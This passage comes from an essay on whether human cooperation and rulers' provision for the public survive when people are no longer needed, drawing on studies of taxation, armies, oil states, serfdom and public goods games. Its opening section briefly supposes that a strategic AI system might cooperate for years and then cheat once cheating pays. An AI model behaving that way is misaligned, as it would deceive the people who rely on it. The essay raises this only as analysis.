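Millidge answers that human kindness came out of harsh competition. People who band together can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, which holds a group together, and anger, which leads members to punish cheats. He adds that competition need not make everyone alike. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, partly because when one species becomes very common, the others gain more from countering it.

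He expects this only under certain conditions. Every party must be weak enough to need allies. There must be gains from trade, and the parties must be able to communicate and remember how others behaved. They must also be unable to calculate the consequences of every action. "Do not steal" is a useful rule for people who cannot work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An AI system that could work it out might cooperate for years and then cheat as soon as cheating would benefit it.

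In some ways AI systems might satisfy these conditions better than people do. Millidge suggests that they could read each other's internal states, which would make deception very difficult, and even merge instead of bargaining. But that doesn't mean they would cooperate with us. In the online discussion of the talk, one commenter pointed out that companies also make agreements and build reputations, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge granted there that cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans". He suggests connecting human brains to AI systems so that people can take part. That might work, but it would work by making people useful partners again, so it wouldn't show that cooperation can outlast the need for it.

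Another commenter distinguished between caring about a friend for his own sake and being friendly because it is useful. The commenter thinks evolved affection is robust, but friendliness learned for its usefulness is as fragile as a child's habit of asking her parents for lifts, which she drops once it stops being useful. If so, people's kindness to each other could survive a change that ended cooperation between strategic machines. Natural selection changes people over many generations, but developers can replace an AI system within months, so competition could remove kindness from machines much sooner than from people. A company or a state can also become less kind quickly, by replacing its leaders.

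### Kindness between unequals

Equal power, the first of Millidge's conditions, matters as much for people as for machines. People evolved among others about as strong as themselves, and most still live that way. In online debates about giving AI human-like social instincts, some have asked whether human kindness is stable only because people have roughly equal power. A commenter on Millidge's talk similarly said that competition seems to have produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humanity's treatment of other species is "not encouraging".

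Experiments with millionaires suggest that people can be generous to those who have no power over them. The millionaires gave more to poor recipients who had no say than to poor recipients who could reject an unfair offer and leave both players with nothing. When recipients had that power, the game felt more like a bargain. Parents also look after babies who have no power over them, though kinship explains much of that.

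But the millionaires lived in a society with courts, newspapers and other rich people, and their power over the recipient lasted only as long as the game. No laboratory can test what decades of unchecked power would do to someone's generosity. People's treatment of animals is a rough comparison. Many people love their dogs and pay for their operations, but eat pigs that spent their lives in crowded sheds. People can evidently be kind to those they have great power over, but they choose who receives that kindness.

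## Have rulers provided for people only when they needed them?

Rulers have often had almost complete power over their subjects. Some built roads, granaries and courts for them, while others took whatever they could. Most explanations of the difference start with what the ruler wanted from the public, usually taxes, soldiers or civil order. AI might one day supply the revenue and the soldiers, and perhaps enforce order too, so it matters how well these explanations fit the historical record.

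### What rulers wanted

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson (1993) found this puzzle in a book about Feng and developed a theory to explain it in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Roving bandits strip a village and leave, so people have little reason to plant the following year. A "stationary bandit", who means to come back every year, gets more by taking only part of the harvest, keeping other thieves away and paying for anything that increases the harvest. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water.

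The larger the ruler's share of the country's income, the more he provides. If he collects a third of any increase, he keeps spending until the last unit spent raises national income by only three units, because his share of the gain then just covers what he spent. The ruler in the earlier model of spending took 40 per cent, so he stopped at 2.5 units. This assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. If he expects to lose it soon, he does better to seize any asset worth more than the tax it would bring him before then.

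Olson argues that an elected majority treats the country better than an autocrat does, because its members also earn a living there. Suppose the voters who control a government earn 60 per cent of market income, tax everybody at 30 per cent and spend the proceeds on themselves. Of every 100 units of extra national income, they get 30 in tax and 42 in after-tax earnings, so they keep spending on public goods until the last unit spent adds only about 1.4 units to national income. If AI took their jobs and cut their share of market income to 5 per cent, they would get only 33.5 of every 100 units, and would stop when the last unit spent added about 3. They would then treat the owners of AI much as Olson's autocrat treats his subjects, taxing them at the rate that raises the most revenue. The voters might live well on that revenue. An autocrat with the same machines would have no such reason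 to spend money on the public, and would gain more by spending it on security and water for his data centres.

The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), put more weight on taxpayers' ability to refuse to pay. Collecting tax by force from millions of people is expensive. It costs less if most people pay because they get something in return and can see that others pay too, and the ruler punishes those who don't. Levi calls this "quasi-voluntary compliance", and it is close to conditional cooperation on a national scale. A ruler who wants it has to offer services and accept some limits on his power. If most of his revenue came from a few AI companies, he would have to bargain with them instead, and they would get the services and the influence over how he rules.

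Soldiers can also bargain with rulers who need them. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that privilege depends on who can fight, or on "the ability to use violence", as quoted in HNN's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005). He compared societies by their military participation ratio, the proportion of the population that the state uses in war. A few armoured horsemen can dominate everyone else, but a state that has to arm most of its men finds it harder to deny them land, pay or votes. Robot armies would bring the ratio close to zero, and on Andreski's theory privilege would grow again. He already thought in 1954 that the growing advantage of organised forces over unarmed people would make it fairly easy to subjugate the population of the whole world.

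In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why elites who feared a revolt would give people the vote instead of money. They argue that the public cannot trust a promise of money, because the elite has little reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. Suppose a revolt would be worth 30 units to the public, the elite can pay at most 5 a year, and people value each year's payment at nine tenths of the one before. Five units every year forever would be worth 50, so people would accept that and not revolt. But if they can threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect payment only in those years, and the promise is worth 9.5. They will then revolt unless the elite gives them something harder to take back, such as the vote.

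If people could revolt this year but AI were about to make revolt permanently impossible, a promise of money would be worth only this year's payment of 5. They would do better to hold out for rights. But Acemoglu and Robinson also describe how elites take democracy back through coups, and rights won before then would offer little protection if AI later made coups easier.

Turchin (2025) argues in *The Great Holocene Transformation* that war between societies drove their development. A soldier who hangs back while his comrades attack is more likely to survive than they are, but an army full of such soldiers loses. Over thousands of years, war would therefore have favoured societies whose institutions got large numbers of people to work together. Turchin thinks the same competition produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improved people's lives. He also says a state's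 survival depends on cohesion, particularly among its elites. If machines did the fighting, war might still reward cohesion among the people who commanded them, but no longer among everyone else.

### What made societies grow

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested this theory against its rivals in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used records from the Seshat database on 373 societies in 35 regions, dating from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured social complexity by a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They then tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 features to find which features best predicted a society's complexity a century later.

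Turchin and colleagues found that agriculture and war best predicted social complexity. The strongest predictor was the arrival of iron weapons and cavalry. In the main regions of Europe and Asia, empires larger than any before appeared three or four centuries after people there began to fight on horseback. The measure of public goods, which combined 12 items such as roads, bridges, canals and food stores, was not in the best model for any measure of complexity. On the statistic used to compare models, a gap of 10 leaves the worse model with essentially no support. Models that combined agriculture with public goods, trade and similar functions trailed the best models by 23 to 63.

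So states seem to have grown large because they had enemies, rather than because they served the public. Turchin and colleagues think roads and markets probably helped keep large states going once they existed. But their test explains how big and organised a society became, and gives very little evidence about who benefited. A king who feared his neighbours could feed his farmers better or make them dig ditches, and his state would count as more complex either way.

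The economist Oded Galor (2026) criticises Turchin's evidence in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. He points out that Seshat contains no direct measure of cooperation. Societies that war destroyed have also left fewer records than those that won, which makes war look more constructive than it was. And groups that already cooperated well could raise armies more easily, so their cooperation may have led them to fight more, rather than resulted from fighting. Using the previous century's wars doesn't solve this, because a society that cooperates well in one century probably did so in the century before. Historians might have found further problems, but Scheidel (2026) reports in *Toward a New Universal History?* that they have largely kept away from this kind of work.

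Galor proposes that the dispositions behind large-scale cooperation developed long before states, in environments that rewarded patience, restraint, caution about losses and investment in children. Where farming rewarded patience, for example, families who planted and stored crops did better, and their habits spread. War, hierarchy and public works came later and turned these dispositions into armies and tax systems where they were already strong, but war tended to break up societies where they were weak.

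If Galor is right, cooperation could survive for some time after rulers stopped needing people, because the older part of it never depended on rulers. But that part developed under scarcity, when patient farmers prospered and impatient ones went hungry, and an economy run by AI might not reward patience in the same way. Galor cites research on the origins of each trait, but he has no direct measure of ancient cooperation either.

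### Rulers who lived on taxes

Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, come closer to the question of who benefited. They tested Levi's theory on 30 states from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, including classical Athens, Ming China, the Aztec empire and the Asante kingdom in what is now Ghana. In 16 of them, taxes on the general population brought in about half or more of the revenue. The other 14 relied mainly on rulers' estates, conquest, control of trade or similar sources. Blanton and Fargher scored every state on the public goods it provided, how accountable its officials were, and how much people could restrain the ruler.

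| Average score | Mainly other income (14 states) | Broad taxes (16 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| Accountable officials | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Control over the ruler | 8.7 | 11.4 |

The public goods scores ranged from 10 to 24, so a gap of nearly seven points is large. The source of revenue accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in scores. This also happened outside Europe. Ming China had a separate body of inspectors to collect complaints about officials. Among the Lozi of southern Africa, the king's chief councillor was always a commoner, whose job included rebuking the king in private. England in the 1330s, by contrast, scored 11 for public goods, one of the lowest results.

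Taxpayers were more likely to get public services than control over their ruler. Tibet taxed its people broadly and scored 19.5 for public goods, but it had the lowest possible score for control over the ruler. The Inca empire scored higher for public goods and almost as low for control. Across all 30 states, the link between public goods and control over the ruler was weak enough to be due to chance. Some states also provided many public goods while getting most of their income from sources other than broad taxation. New Kingdom Egypt, for example, scored 20 for public goods.

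Every ruler in the table needed human labour. Somebody had to work the royal estates, and Blanton and Fargher put income from palace slaves in the same category as income from conquest. The 16 differed from the rest because they drew their income from a wide public, much of which could hide grain, stall or complain. This supports Levi's theory about bargaining better than the idea that being useful is enough to make rulers provide for people.

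The study compares states at only one period each, so it cannot rule out that good government made taxes easier to collect. Blanton and Fargher did the scoring themselves, though they scored most states separately and then compared notes. They tried to measure whether people could leave for another territory, which should have given subjects more bargaining power, but the results were mixed. They gave up on measuring whether people paid their taxes because the records were too poor, so the study does not show whether well-treated subjects cooperated more.

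### Soldiers, schools and votes

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used taxes on the rich to test the idea that mass armies reduce privilege. They compared changes in top inheritance tax rates between countries that mobilised for mass warfare and countries that did not, using data from 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. They made the same comparison for countries that extended the vote. Mass warfare raised rates strongly, but they found little sign that extending the vote had any effect. The top rate of income tax in the United States also rose during the First World War, from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

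Scheve and Stasavage think the rich paid because people argued that if the state could conscript poor men to fight, it was only fair to conscript rich men's money too. That argument doesn't apply when machines do the fighting, because no one is conscripted.

Mass armies depended on railways for transport and supplies, and later weapons made those armies less useful. Most rich countries have since ended conscription, and their top tax rates have fallen substantially. Yet public social spending in richer OECD countries rose from roughly 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 20 per cent before the 2020 pandemic. Rulers who needed far fewer soldiers kept paying pensions and hospital bills, though they still needed workers and faced voters.

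Military service did not always bring rights, either. Yagil Levy argues that groups differ in their ability to convert service into rewards in civilian life, which he calls convertibility. More than 350,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and most of those from the South went home to states that stopped them voting for more than four decades. The army had needed them, but they had few allies in Congress who could demand rights in return for their service.

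Military rivalry also led states to spend more on schools. In *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Torsten Persson and two colleagues studied European countries over about 150 years and a larger set of countries since the Second World War. They found that governments invested more in primary education when they faced a military threat, and that democracies reacted more strongly than autocracies. In the standard example, France lost a war to Prussia in 1871, many people attributed the defeat to Prussian schooling, and within about a decade the French government made primary school free and compulsory. A state that expected to fight with drones would have less reason to teach every recruit skills such as map reading.

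Agustina Paglayan's research suggests that governments often built schools for a different reason, to teach children to obey. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she used data on 109 countries over 200 years and found that becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary enrolment on average. In three quarters of the countries that became democracies, most children already had access to a primary school. *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government built up schooling particularly in the provinces that had rebelled, hoping to raise children who would obey.

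A school can serve both purposes, since a literate and obedient population makes good soldiers and doesn't rebel. If governments build schools for skills, they will lose interest when AI has those skills, but if they build them for obedience, they might keep paying for schools as long as they fear their own people. Pupils might then learn mainly to do as they are told. Enrolment would be high in both free and unfree countries, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

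The evidence on the vote favours Acemoglu and Robinson. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), studied 12 European countries from 1820 to 1938. Fear of revolt is hard to observe, because a government that feels it may extend the vote and so prevent the revolt. Aidt and Jensen therefore used revolutions in other countries as a measure, since news of them would frighten elites at home. Extensions of the vote tended to follow these revolutions. Aidt and Raphaël Franck found something similar within England. Constituencies within ten kilometres of the Swing Riots, in which rioters broke machines, were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The rioters mostly did not get the vote in 1832, but they helped to frighten other people into supporting a reform that outlasted the riots.

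### Oil states

Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil, which has let some rulers pay for a government without taxing their people much. The best-known test of whether oil makes countries less democratic is the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross allowed for income, religion and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments could keep taxes low and hand out benefits, they could spend more on security forces, and their people were slower to move into the kinds of work and education that help them organise.

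Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed, arguing in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich autocracies may have been autocracies for reasons unrelated to oil. They collected data going back to 1800 and tested whether individual countries became less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already one of the world's largest oil exporters.

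Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the period matters. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments in many producing countries took over the industry. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. This seems a fair reading of the dispute, because oil's effect on people's rights depends on who gets the money. It also suggests that evidence from one stage of an industry may be a poor guide to the next, which should worry anyone who is reassured by how AI companies and governments deal with each other today.

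Norway shows that a public with firm control over its government can keep that control when the state grows rich from oil. Oil companies found a large field there in 1969, and the state now holds a huge investment fund from which parliament draws a few per cent a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes. The government could tax them less, but it has left the old bargain in place. Equatorial Guinea found large amounts of oil in the 1990s under a dictator who had seized power in 1979. It became one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people stayed poor.

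Gulf monarchies such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are harder to classify, because they have given their citizens free schooling and health care, cheap housing and well-paid government jobs, although their economies hardly depend on citizens' work. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do jobs such as construction and taxi driving. The rulers need the foreigners' labour far more than the citizens', but have given them far less. For decades employers could stop migrants from changing jobs, and migrants who made trouble could expect to be deported. The ruling families could not deport citizens, and had always depended on their loyalty. In these countries, what people receive has depended on citizenship and the ability to cause trouble, almost regardless of who does the work.

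The citizens' position still has a weakness, because rulers can respond to unrest with temporary payments or force. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and benefits. This was the kind of temporary payment Acemoglu and Robinson describe, made when revolt was a threat and without granting citizens the vote. Bahrain, which had less money and larger protests, used force. Many of its police were foreign recruits with no relatives among the protesters, which made them about as close to an automated force as a human one can be.

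AI differs from oil in ways that mostly make things worse for the public. Oil money can pay a policeman but can't replace him, so even the richest emir needs men who will follow orders. Oil states also sell to economies that run on human work, hire engineers educated by other governments, and face some pressure from abroad over how they treat people. If every large country could do without its workers, these outside influences would disappear. Oil also leaves a teacher as productive as she was before, as shown in the earlier model of spending.

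An oil field is in one place, so whoever controls the land gets the income. If useful AI ran cheaply on ordinary equipment, ownership could be much wider than it ever was with oil, which could help. But the most capable systems currently need very large data centres, which are about as easy to guard as an oil field.

### Needed and coerced

Slavery is hard to explain if rulers look after people because they need them. The cotton planters of the American South depended heavily on enslaved workers. By 1860 the South held nearly four million people in slavery, and by common estimates their market value exceeded that of all the country's railways and factories. Yet several southern states made it a crime to teach them to read.

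Olson argued that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to cover the cost of guarding him. Slavery became profitable only once people could produce more. By the earlier formula for mutual dependence, a slaveholder even had a stake in the person he owned, since he lost money if that person died. But his stake was in the person's work, and he used both food and the whip to keep people working.

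The Black Death is close to a natural experiment on labour scarcity. Between 1347 and 1351 the plague killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, and the survivors' work became much more valuable. English landowners immediately tried to hold wages down. A 1351 law capped wages at their pre-plague level and punished workers who left their employers. The law eventually failed because lords who were short of workers kept hiring away each other's peasants. By the middle of the fifteenth century English labourers' real wages had about doubled, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England. East of the river Elbe, lords instead tightened serfdom. A Polish law of 1520 required peasants to work at least one day a week for their lord, and many soon owed far more. In 1649 Russia removed the time limit on hunting down runaway serfs.

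A made-up example shows how the same shortage of workers could lead to either freedom or serfdom. Suppose a peasant's work is worth 14 units to his lord and he could earn 11 elsewhere. If he is free, the lord has to pay him 11 and keeps 3. If he is a serf, the lord gives him 2 units of food and also pays to stop him escaping. Where towns shelter runaways and neighbouring lords hire them, stopping him costs 10, so the lord keeps 2 and is better off with a free worker. Where lords send back each other's runaways, stopping him costs only 3, so the lord keeps 9. Scarcity made the peasant equally valuable in both places, but he could escape more easily in the first.

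The historian Robert Brenner made much the same point in 1976 against colleagues who explained the end of serfdom by population alone. He thought western villagers had long acted together against their lords, while lords had founded many of the eastern villages and kept more power over them. Other differences between east and west complicate the comparison, though. Serfdom tightened in the east mostly a century or more after the plague, when western cities were buying eastern grain. Ancient pollen studied by Adam Izdebski and colleagues (2022) also suggests that farming in parts of Poland and the Baltic region hardly shrank in the plague years, so labour there may never have become as scarce as in the west.

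More hopefully, advanced AI would remove the main economic reason for forcing people to work. If machines cut the value of the peasant's work from 14 units to 2, food and guards would cost more than he produces, and no lord would want him as a serf. The danger for people whose work has lost its value is instead that somebody wants their land, or simply doesn't care what becomes of them.

### When the need ended

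Rulers took an interest in people because they needed them. That is why they kept bandits off the farms, counted the population and minded when it fell. But need doesn't explain how much people received. Planters needed slaves and gave them next to nothing, and the Gulf's rulers give their citizens a great deal despite barely needing their work. What people received depended on their bargaining power: whether they could leave, hide their grain, riot, vote or find allies, and how hard it was for a ruler to stop them.

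But people's bargaining power often came from being needed, and they could lose it when the need ended, as happened in the Scottish Highlands. Around 1800, landlords there made a good deal of money from kelp, a seaweed that tenants gathered and burned for industry. To keep these workers, the landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. In the 1820s the price of kelp collapsed. The tenants had gained almost no rights during the generation when their labour was needed. Landlords who had lobbied against emigration began to pay tenants' fares to Canada, and evicted many others to make room for sheep.

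Their descendants did better, even though the landlords needed them no more than before. In the 1880s Highland tenants refused to pay rent, occupied grazing land and fought the police sent to evict them. The government sent troops to Skye, but it also faced pressure from newspapers, sympathisers in the cities and, after 1884, the tenants' own votes. In 1886 Parliament gave them security of tenure and a commission that could lower their rents. The tenants were not economically necessary to the people who conceded these rights, but the state still relied on human policemen and soldiers, and its ministers could lose an election.

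## Does concentrated power make the public less cooperative?

The Highland tenants who stopped paying rent in the 1880s faced the same temptation to free-ride as players in a public goods game. Every tenant would gain if rents fell, but anyone who withheld rent risked eviction, so each had a reason to pay and let his neighbours take the risk. Enough of them still withheld rent to keep the strike going, so people can evidently cooperate well even when somebody else has most of the power.

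Power is concentrated when only a few people can make the main decisions and others cannot check them. This could damage cooperation in several ways. The rich and the poor may have too little influence over each other, officials may sell exemptions from the rules, neighbours may inform on one another, and rivals for high office may break rules that everyone else then stops respecting. But a central authority can also stop free-riding, and people shut out of power often help each other. Nobody can run an experiment on a whole society, so the evidence comes from small games that each isolate one mechanism and from comparisons between places with different histories.

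### Unequal stakes

Conditional cooperators keep each other contributing by threatening to stop, which works only if each of them has enough to withhold. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out how unequal people can become before this threat fails. In the two-player version of their game, each player has an endowment *e* and a productivity *r*. The game multiplies each player's contribution by that player's *r*, then splits the total equally between them.

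A player who contributes everything gets back *r*/2 of each unit, so keeping the money saves (1 − *r*/2)*e* in the current round. The price is losing half of what the partner's contributions would have produced in later rounds. If *δ* is the chance of another round, and *r*′ and *e*′ belong to the partner, full cooperation can last only if both players satisfy

*δ* × *r*′*e*′/2 ≥ (1 − *r*/2) × *e*.

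The table applies this condition to the five versions of the game that Hauser and colleagues tested.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Chance of another round must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| More productive player is richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
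| More productive player is poorer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | No chance is high enough |

In the experiment, 436 people recruited online played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Pairs with equal productivity but unequal endowments contributed less than pairs equal in both. When the more productive player was also the richer one, contributions were high and pairs earned more than in any other version. Cooperation broke down when the more productive player was poorer. In 12.4 per cent of those rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 of their units and the richer player gave 25 of 75. People can disagree at length about whether it is fairer to give equal amounts or equal shares.

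In *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital*, however, Xu (2023) reviewed many other experiments and found compelling evidence that inequality undermines trust, discourages cooperation and encourages unethical behaviour. Its effect on generosity was less clear.

The owners of advanced AI would be both the richest and the most productive people in society, which seems similar to the version of the experiment that worked best, but the same formula limits how unequal the players can be. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation can last only if the richer player has at most 13 times as much as the poorer one, even if the game is certain to continue. Beyond that, the poorer player has too little to withhold for it to matter to the richer one. The experiment tested ratios only up to three to one, so this limit is an untested prediction. It also applies only between rich and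 poor players, so the poor could still influence each other as much as before.

### Leaders who take bribes

When people cannot stop each other from free-riding, they can give someone the power to punish free-riders. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment, published by Muthukrishna and three colleagues in 2017, that tested what happens when that person is corruptible. The 274 participants, all in Canada, played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. Each round, the computer randomly picked a new leader, who could use tax money to punish the others. In a second version, players could also offer the leader some of their own money. For each player, the leader then chose whether to take the payment, punish the player or do nothing. The instructions never described the payment as a bribe.

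Contributions to the public good fell by 25 per cent when players could pay the leader. Leaders who could punish more severely were about twice as likely to accept the money. This reverses the usual finding that a stronger enforcer gets people to contribute more.

This happens because a leader can earn more from bribes than from the shared pot. Suppose a group has five members, and the game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. If the other four each put one unit into the pot, the leader's share is 1.28 units. If they each give her that unit as a bribe, she gets 4. She therefore does best by punishing people who don't bribe her, and the more she can harm them, the more readily they will pay.

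Muthukrishna and his colleagues also tried to reduce the corruption by letting players see what leaders did. This helped when leaders had strong powers to punish or when contributions earned a high return. When the return was low, showing players everything leaders did brought contributions almost back to their level without bribery if leaders were strong, but made no difference if they were weak. In the weak-leader case, showing only how much leaders contributed made matters worse. Players apparently learned that leaders gave little and concluded that they would be foolish to give more.

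Muthukrishna regards bribery as a form of cooperation, since two people help each other in a way that harms everyone else. A minister who gives his daughter a government contract is also cooperating, within his family. So under corrupt rulers people may cooperate as much as ever, but with cousins, friends and useful officials instead of with the public.

AI could remove some of this corruption. If a program checked tax returns instead of a clerk, citizens who used to bribe the clerk might have to pay the tax. But the person who controls the program can still sell exemptions. In the experiment, the leader changed every round and received an equal share of the public good. Somebody who permanently controlled all enforcement and had private doctors and roads would benefit less from public goods, and so would have even less reason to prefer contributions to bribes.

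### Enforcers people accept

Honest enforcement works better when people accept the enforcer's right to do the job. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) tested this with Ugandan farmers in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*. The 1,543 farmers (F1000, *Legitimate authority?*) belonged to 50 producer cooperatives, so they already had experience of shared work and real officials. They played a public goods game in which only one person, the monitor, could punish. Some groups elected their monitor, while the researchers chose the monitor for other groups at random. Monitors had the same powers either way, but farmers responded more to the authority of an elected one.

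This experiment separates the effects of legitimacy and power more cleanly than a historical comparison could. But the monitor was chosen by lottery, so the farmers had no reason to resent her. They might have cooperated less with someone who had seized the position.

Concentrating the power to punish can also protect people who contribute. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 people in 16 cities played the four-player game described earlier, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Bryson explains that players could see what the others had contributed but could not tell who had punished them. When punishment was possible, contributions averaged 18 units in Boston, where players rarely punished anyone for being generous, and 5.7 in Athens, where they often did.

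Cooperation seems to have depended more on whether people trusted the rules than on how many people had made them. People punished generous players more in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against cheating on taxes or fares, so bad government might make people turn on each other. But players in Chengdu and Minsk, both under authoritarian governments, contributed about 13 or 14 units, more than twice as much as players in democratic Athens.

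Bryson suggests that spiteful punishment is a way of competing for status, which may be more worthwhile where people are poorer and their rank affects whether they get by. Concentrated power could make rank matter a great deal even in a rich society. If people's homes and incomes depended on the favour of a few AI owners, they might see a conspicuously generous neighbour as a rival for that favour.

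*Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment but does not increase cooperation* reports a 30-round experiment in which players had imperfect information about what others had done. Giving one person all the power to punish ended perverse punishment but did not increase cooperation. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players move between groups with different systems of punishment. How well a central punisher did compared with the alternatives depended on how clearly people's contributions could be seen and on whether generous players escaped punishment.

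AI-based enforcement could record contributions accurately and apply the same rule to everyone. The Ugandan result suggests that people would also care who had chosen the rule. They might comply with an accurate system imposed by a company or a general without offering the additional cooperation that farmers gave to a monitor they had elected.

### Honesty where leaders cheat

When rulers break their own rules, other people may learn to break them too. Gächter and Schulz (2016) tested this in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, with 2,568 young people in 23 countries. Each participant rolled a die twice in private and reported the first roll. They earned as many units of money as the number they reported, except that a six earned nothing. Honest reports would earn 2.5 units on average. If everyone reported the better-paying of their two rolls, the average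 would be 3.47, and if everyone lied to earn the maximum, it would be 5.

The researchers compared these reports with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country in 2003. Participants claimed about 3.2 units on average in countries with little rule-breaking and about 3.5 in countries with a lot. Most were children in 2003, so they could not have caused the corruption the index measured. They may have picked up their habits from the adults around them, although poverty or some older difference between the countries could have produced both the corruption and the lying.

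The difference is also fairly small. Even where officials were most corrupt, people lied far less than they could have, and typically in ways they could excuse to themselves. In the bribery experiment, players who had grown up in more corrupt countries were somewhat more willing to take bribes as leaders, but Canadian-born players whose families came from such countries were less willing than others. Habits learned under bad government can apparently disappear within a generation if people move somewhere better, though a worldwide concentration of power might leave them nowhere better to move.

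### Two states with opposite legacies

In one experiment in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), by Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel, people whose ancestors came from the Kuba Kingdom cheated more than people whose ancestors came from just outside it. King Shyaam founded the kingdom early in the seventeenth century, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. It had courts with juries, a police force, taxes and an unwritten constitution that divided power between different bodies. Its neighbours lived in independent villages and small chiefdoms. Participants in the experiment rolled a die in private to decide who should get some money, so the researchers could detect cheating only from the averages.

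Melissa Dell, Nathan Lane and Pablo Querubin found nearly the reverse in *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (2018). Northern Vietnam belonged to Dai Viet, a centralised state that governed through villages. Much of the south was on the edge of the Khmer empire, where power depended on personal ties between patrons and clients. Dell and colleagues compared places on either side of the 1698 frontier between the two. Places that had been under Dai Viet for longer have been richer over the past 150 years, and their people have been better at organising to provide public goods and help the poor.

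Dai Viet left its people more to do together than the Kuba state did. Lowes and colleagues suggest that Kuba parents had less reason to teach their children to follow rules, because courts and police already enforced them. In Dai Viet, each village owed the state taxes and recruits as a unit, and its members had to divide the burden among themselves. Villagers therefore got regular practice in settling who owed what, and the habit continued after the state was gone.

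This explanation fits both cases, but with only two cases, many others could fit too. The studies also measured different behaviors, and someone who cheats a stranger in a die-rolling game might still help repair the village well. More than a century of colonial and Congolese rule separates the Kuba Kingdom from the people who played the game. The Kuba also divided power between several bodies, so their history is better evidence about effective government than about unchecked rulers.

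If the explanation is right, AI could push governments towards the Kuba pattern. Dai Viet relied on villages partly because an emperor could not assess every household himself. A government with enough AI could assess them all, send each its own tax bill and settle disputes without asking the neighbours. Services might improve, but people would have less practice running things together. A government could avoid this by leaving some decisions and budgets to local people, even if machines could handle them more cheaply.

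### Too many people for the top posts

Peter Turchin, whose work on war and the growth of states appeared earlier, has a separate theory about how powerful societies fall apart. It begins with what he calls a "wealth pump" that moves income from workers to the rich. He argues that American wages stopped keeping up with productivity in the late 1970s, and that the number of people worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, then grew tenfold by the 2010s. Some of them wanted political office, and universities were also producing more graduates who expected influential careers. Turchin calls this "elite overproduction", meaning that far more people seek elite positions than there are positions to fill.

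In an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann (*Are we overproducing elites and instability?*, Grossmann, 2023), Turchin compared this to a game of musical chairs in which players keep joining but the number of chairs stays the same. A modest increase in players can create many more losers. If 110 people compete for 100 posts, ten lose, but if 150 compete, 50 lose. Turchin thinks some competition is healthy but too much destroys cooperation, because people who expect to lose start breaking the rules. Some losers become what he calls counter-elites, who organise the anger of poorly paid workers against the people in charge.

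In the same interview, on 28 June 2023, Turchin predicted that AI would make this worse. He considers lawyers especially dangerous because they are ambitious and good at organising, and Lenin, Castro and Lincoln all trained in or practised law. He said America was already producing three lawyers for every position, and that the AI of the time could do 45 per cent of their work, which would raise the ratio to about six to one. Elsewhere he has contrasted displaced graduates with the horses that cars and tractors replaced, which could not resist as their number in America fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. He expects the shock from generative AI to come within about a decade, so his forecast runs until roughly 2033.

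He calculates as if automating 45 per cent of lawyers' work would remove 45 per cent of their jobs. But cheaper legal work might lead people to buy more of it, and a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time can take on more clients. So far law graduates have done better than he expected. The National Association for Law Placement reported record employment for Americans who finished law school in 2024.

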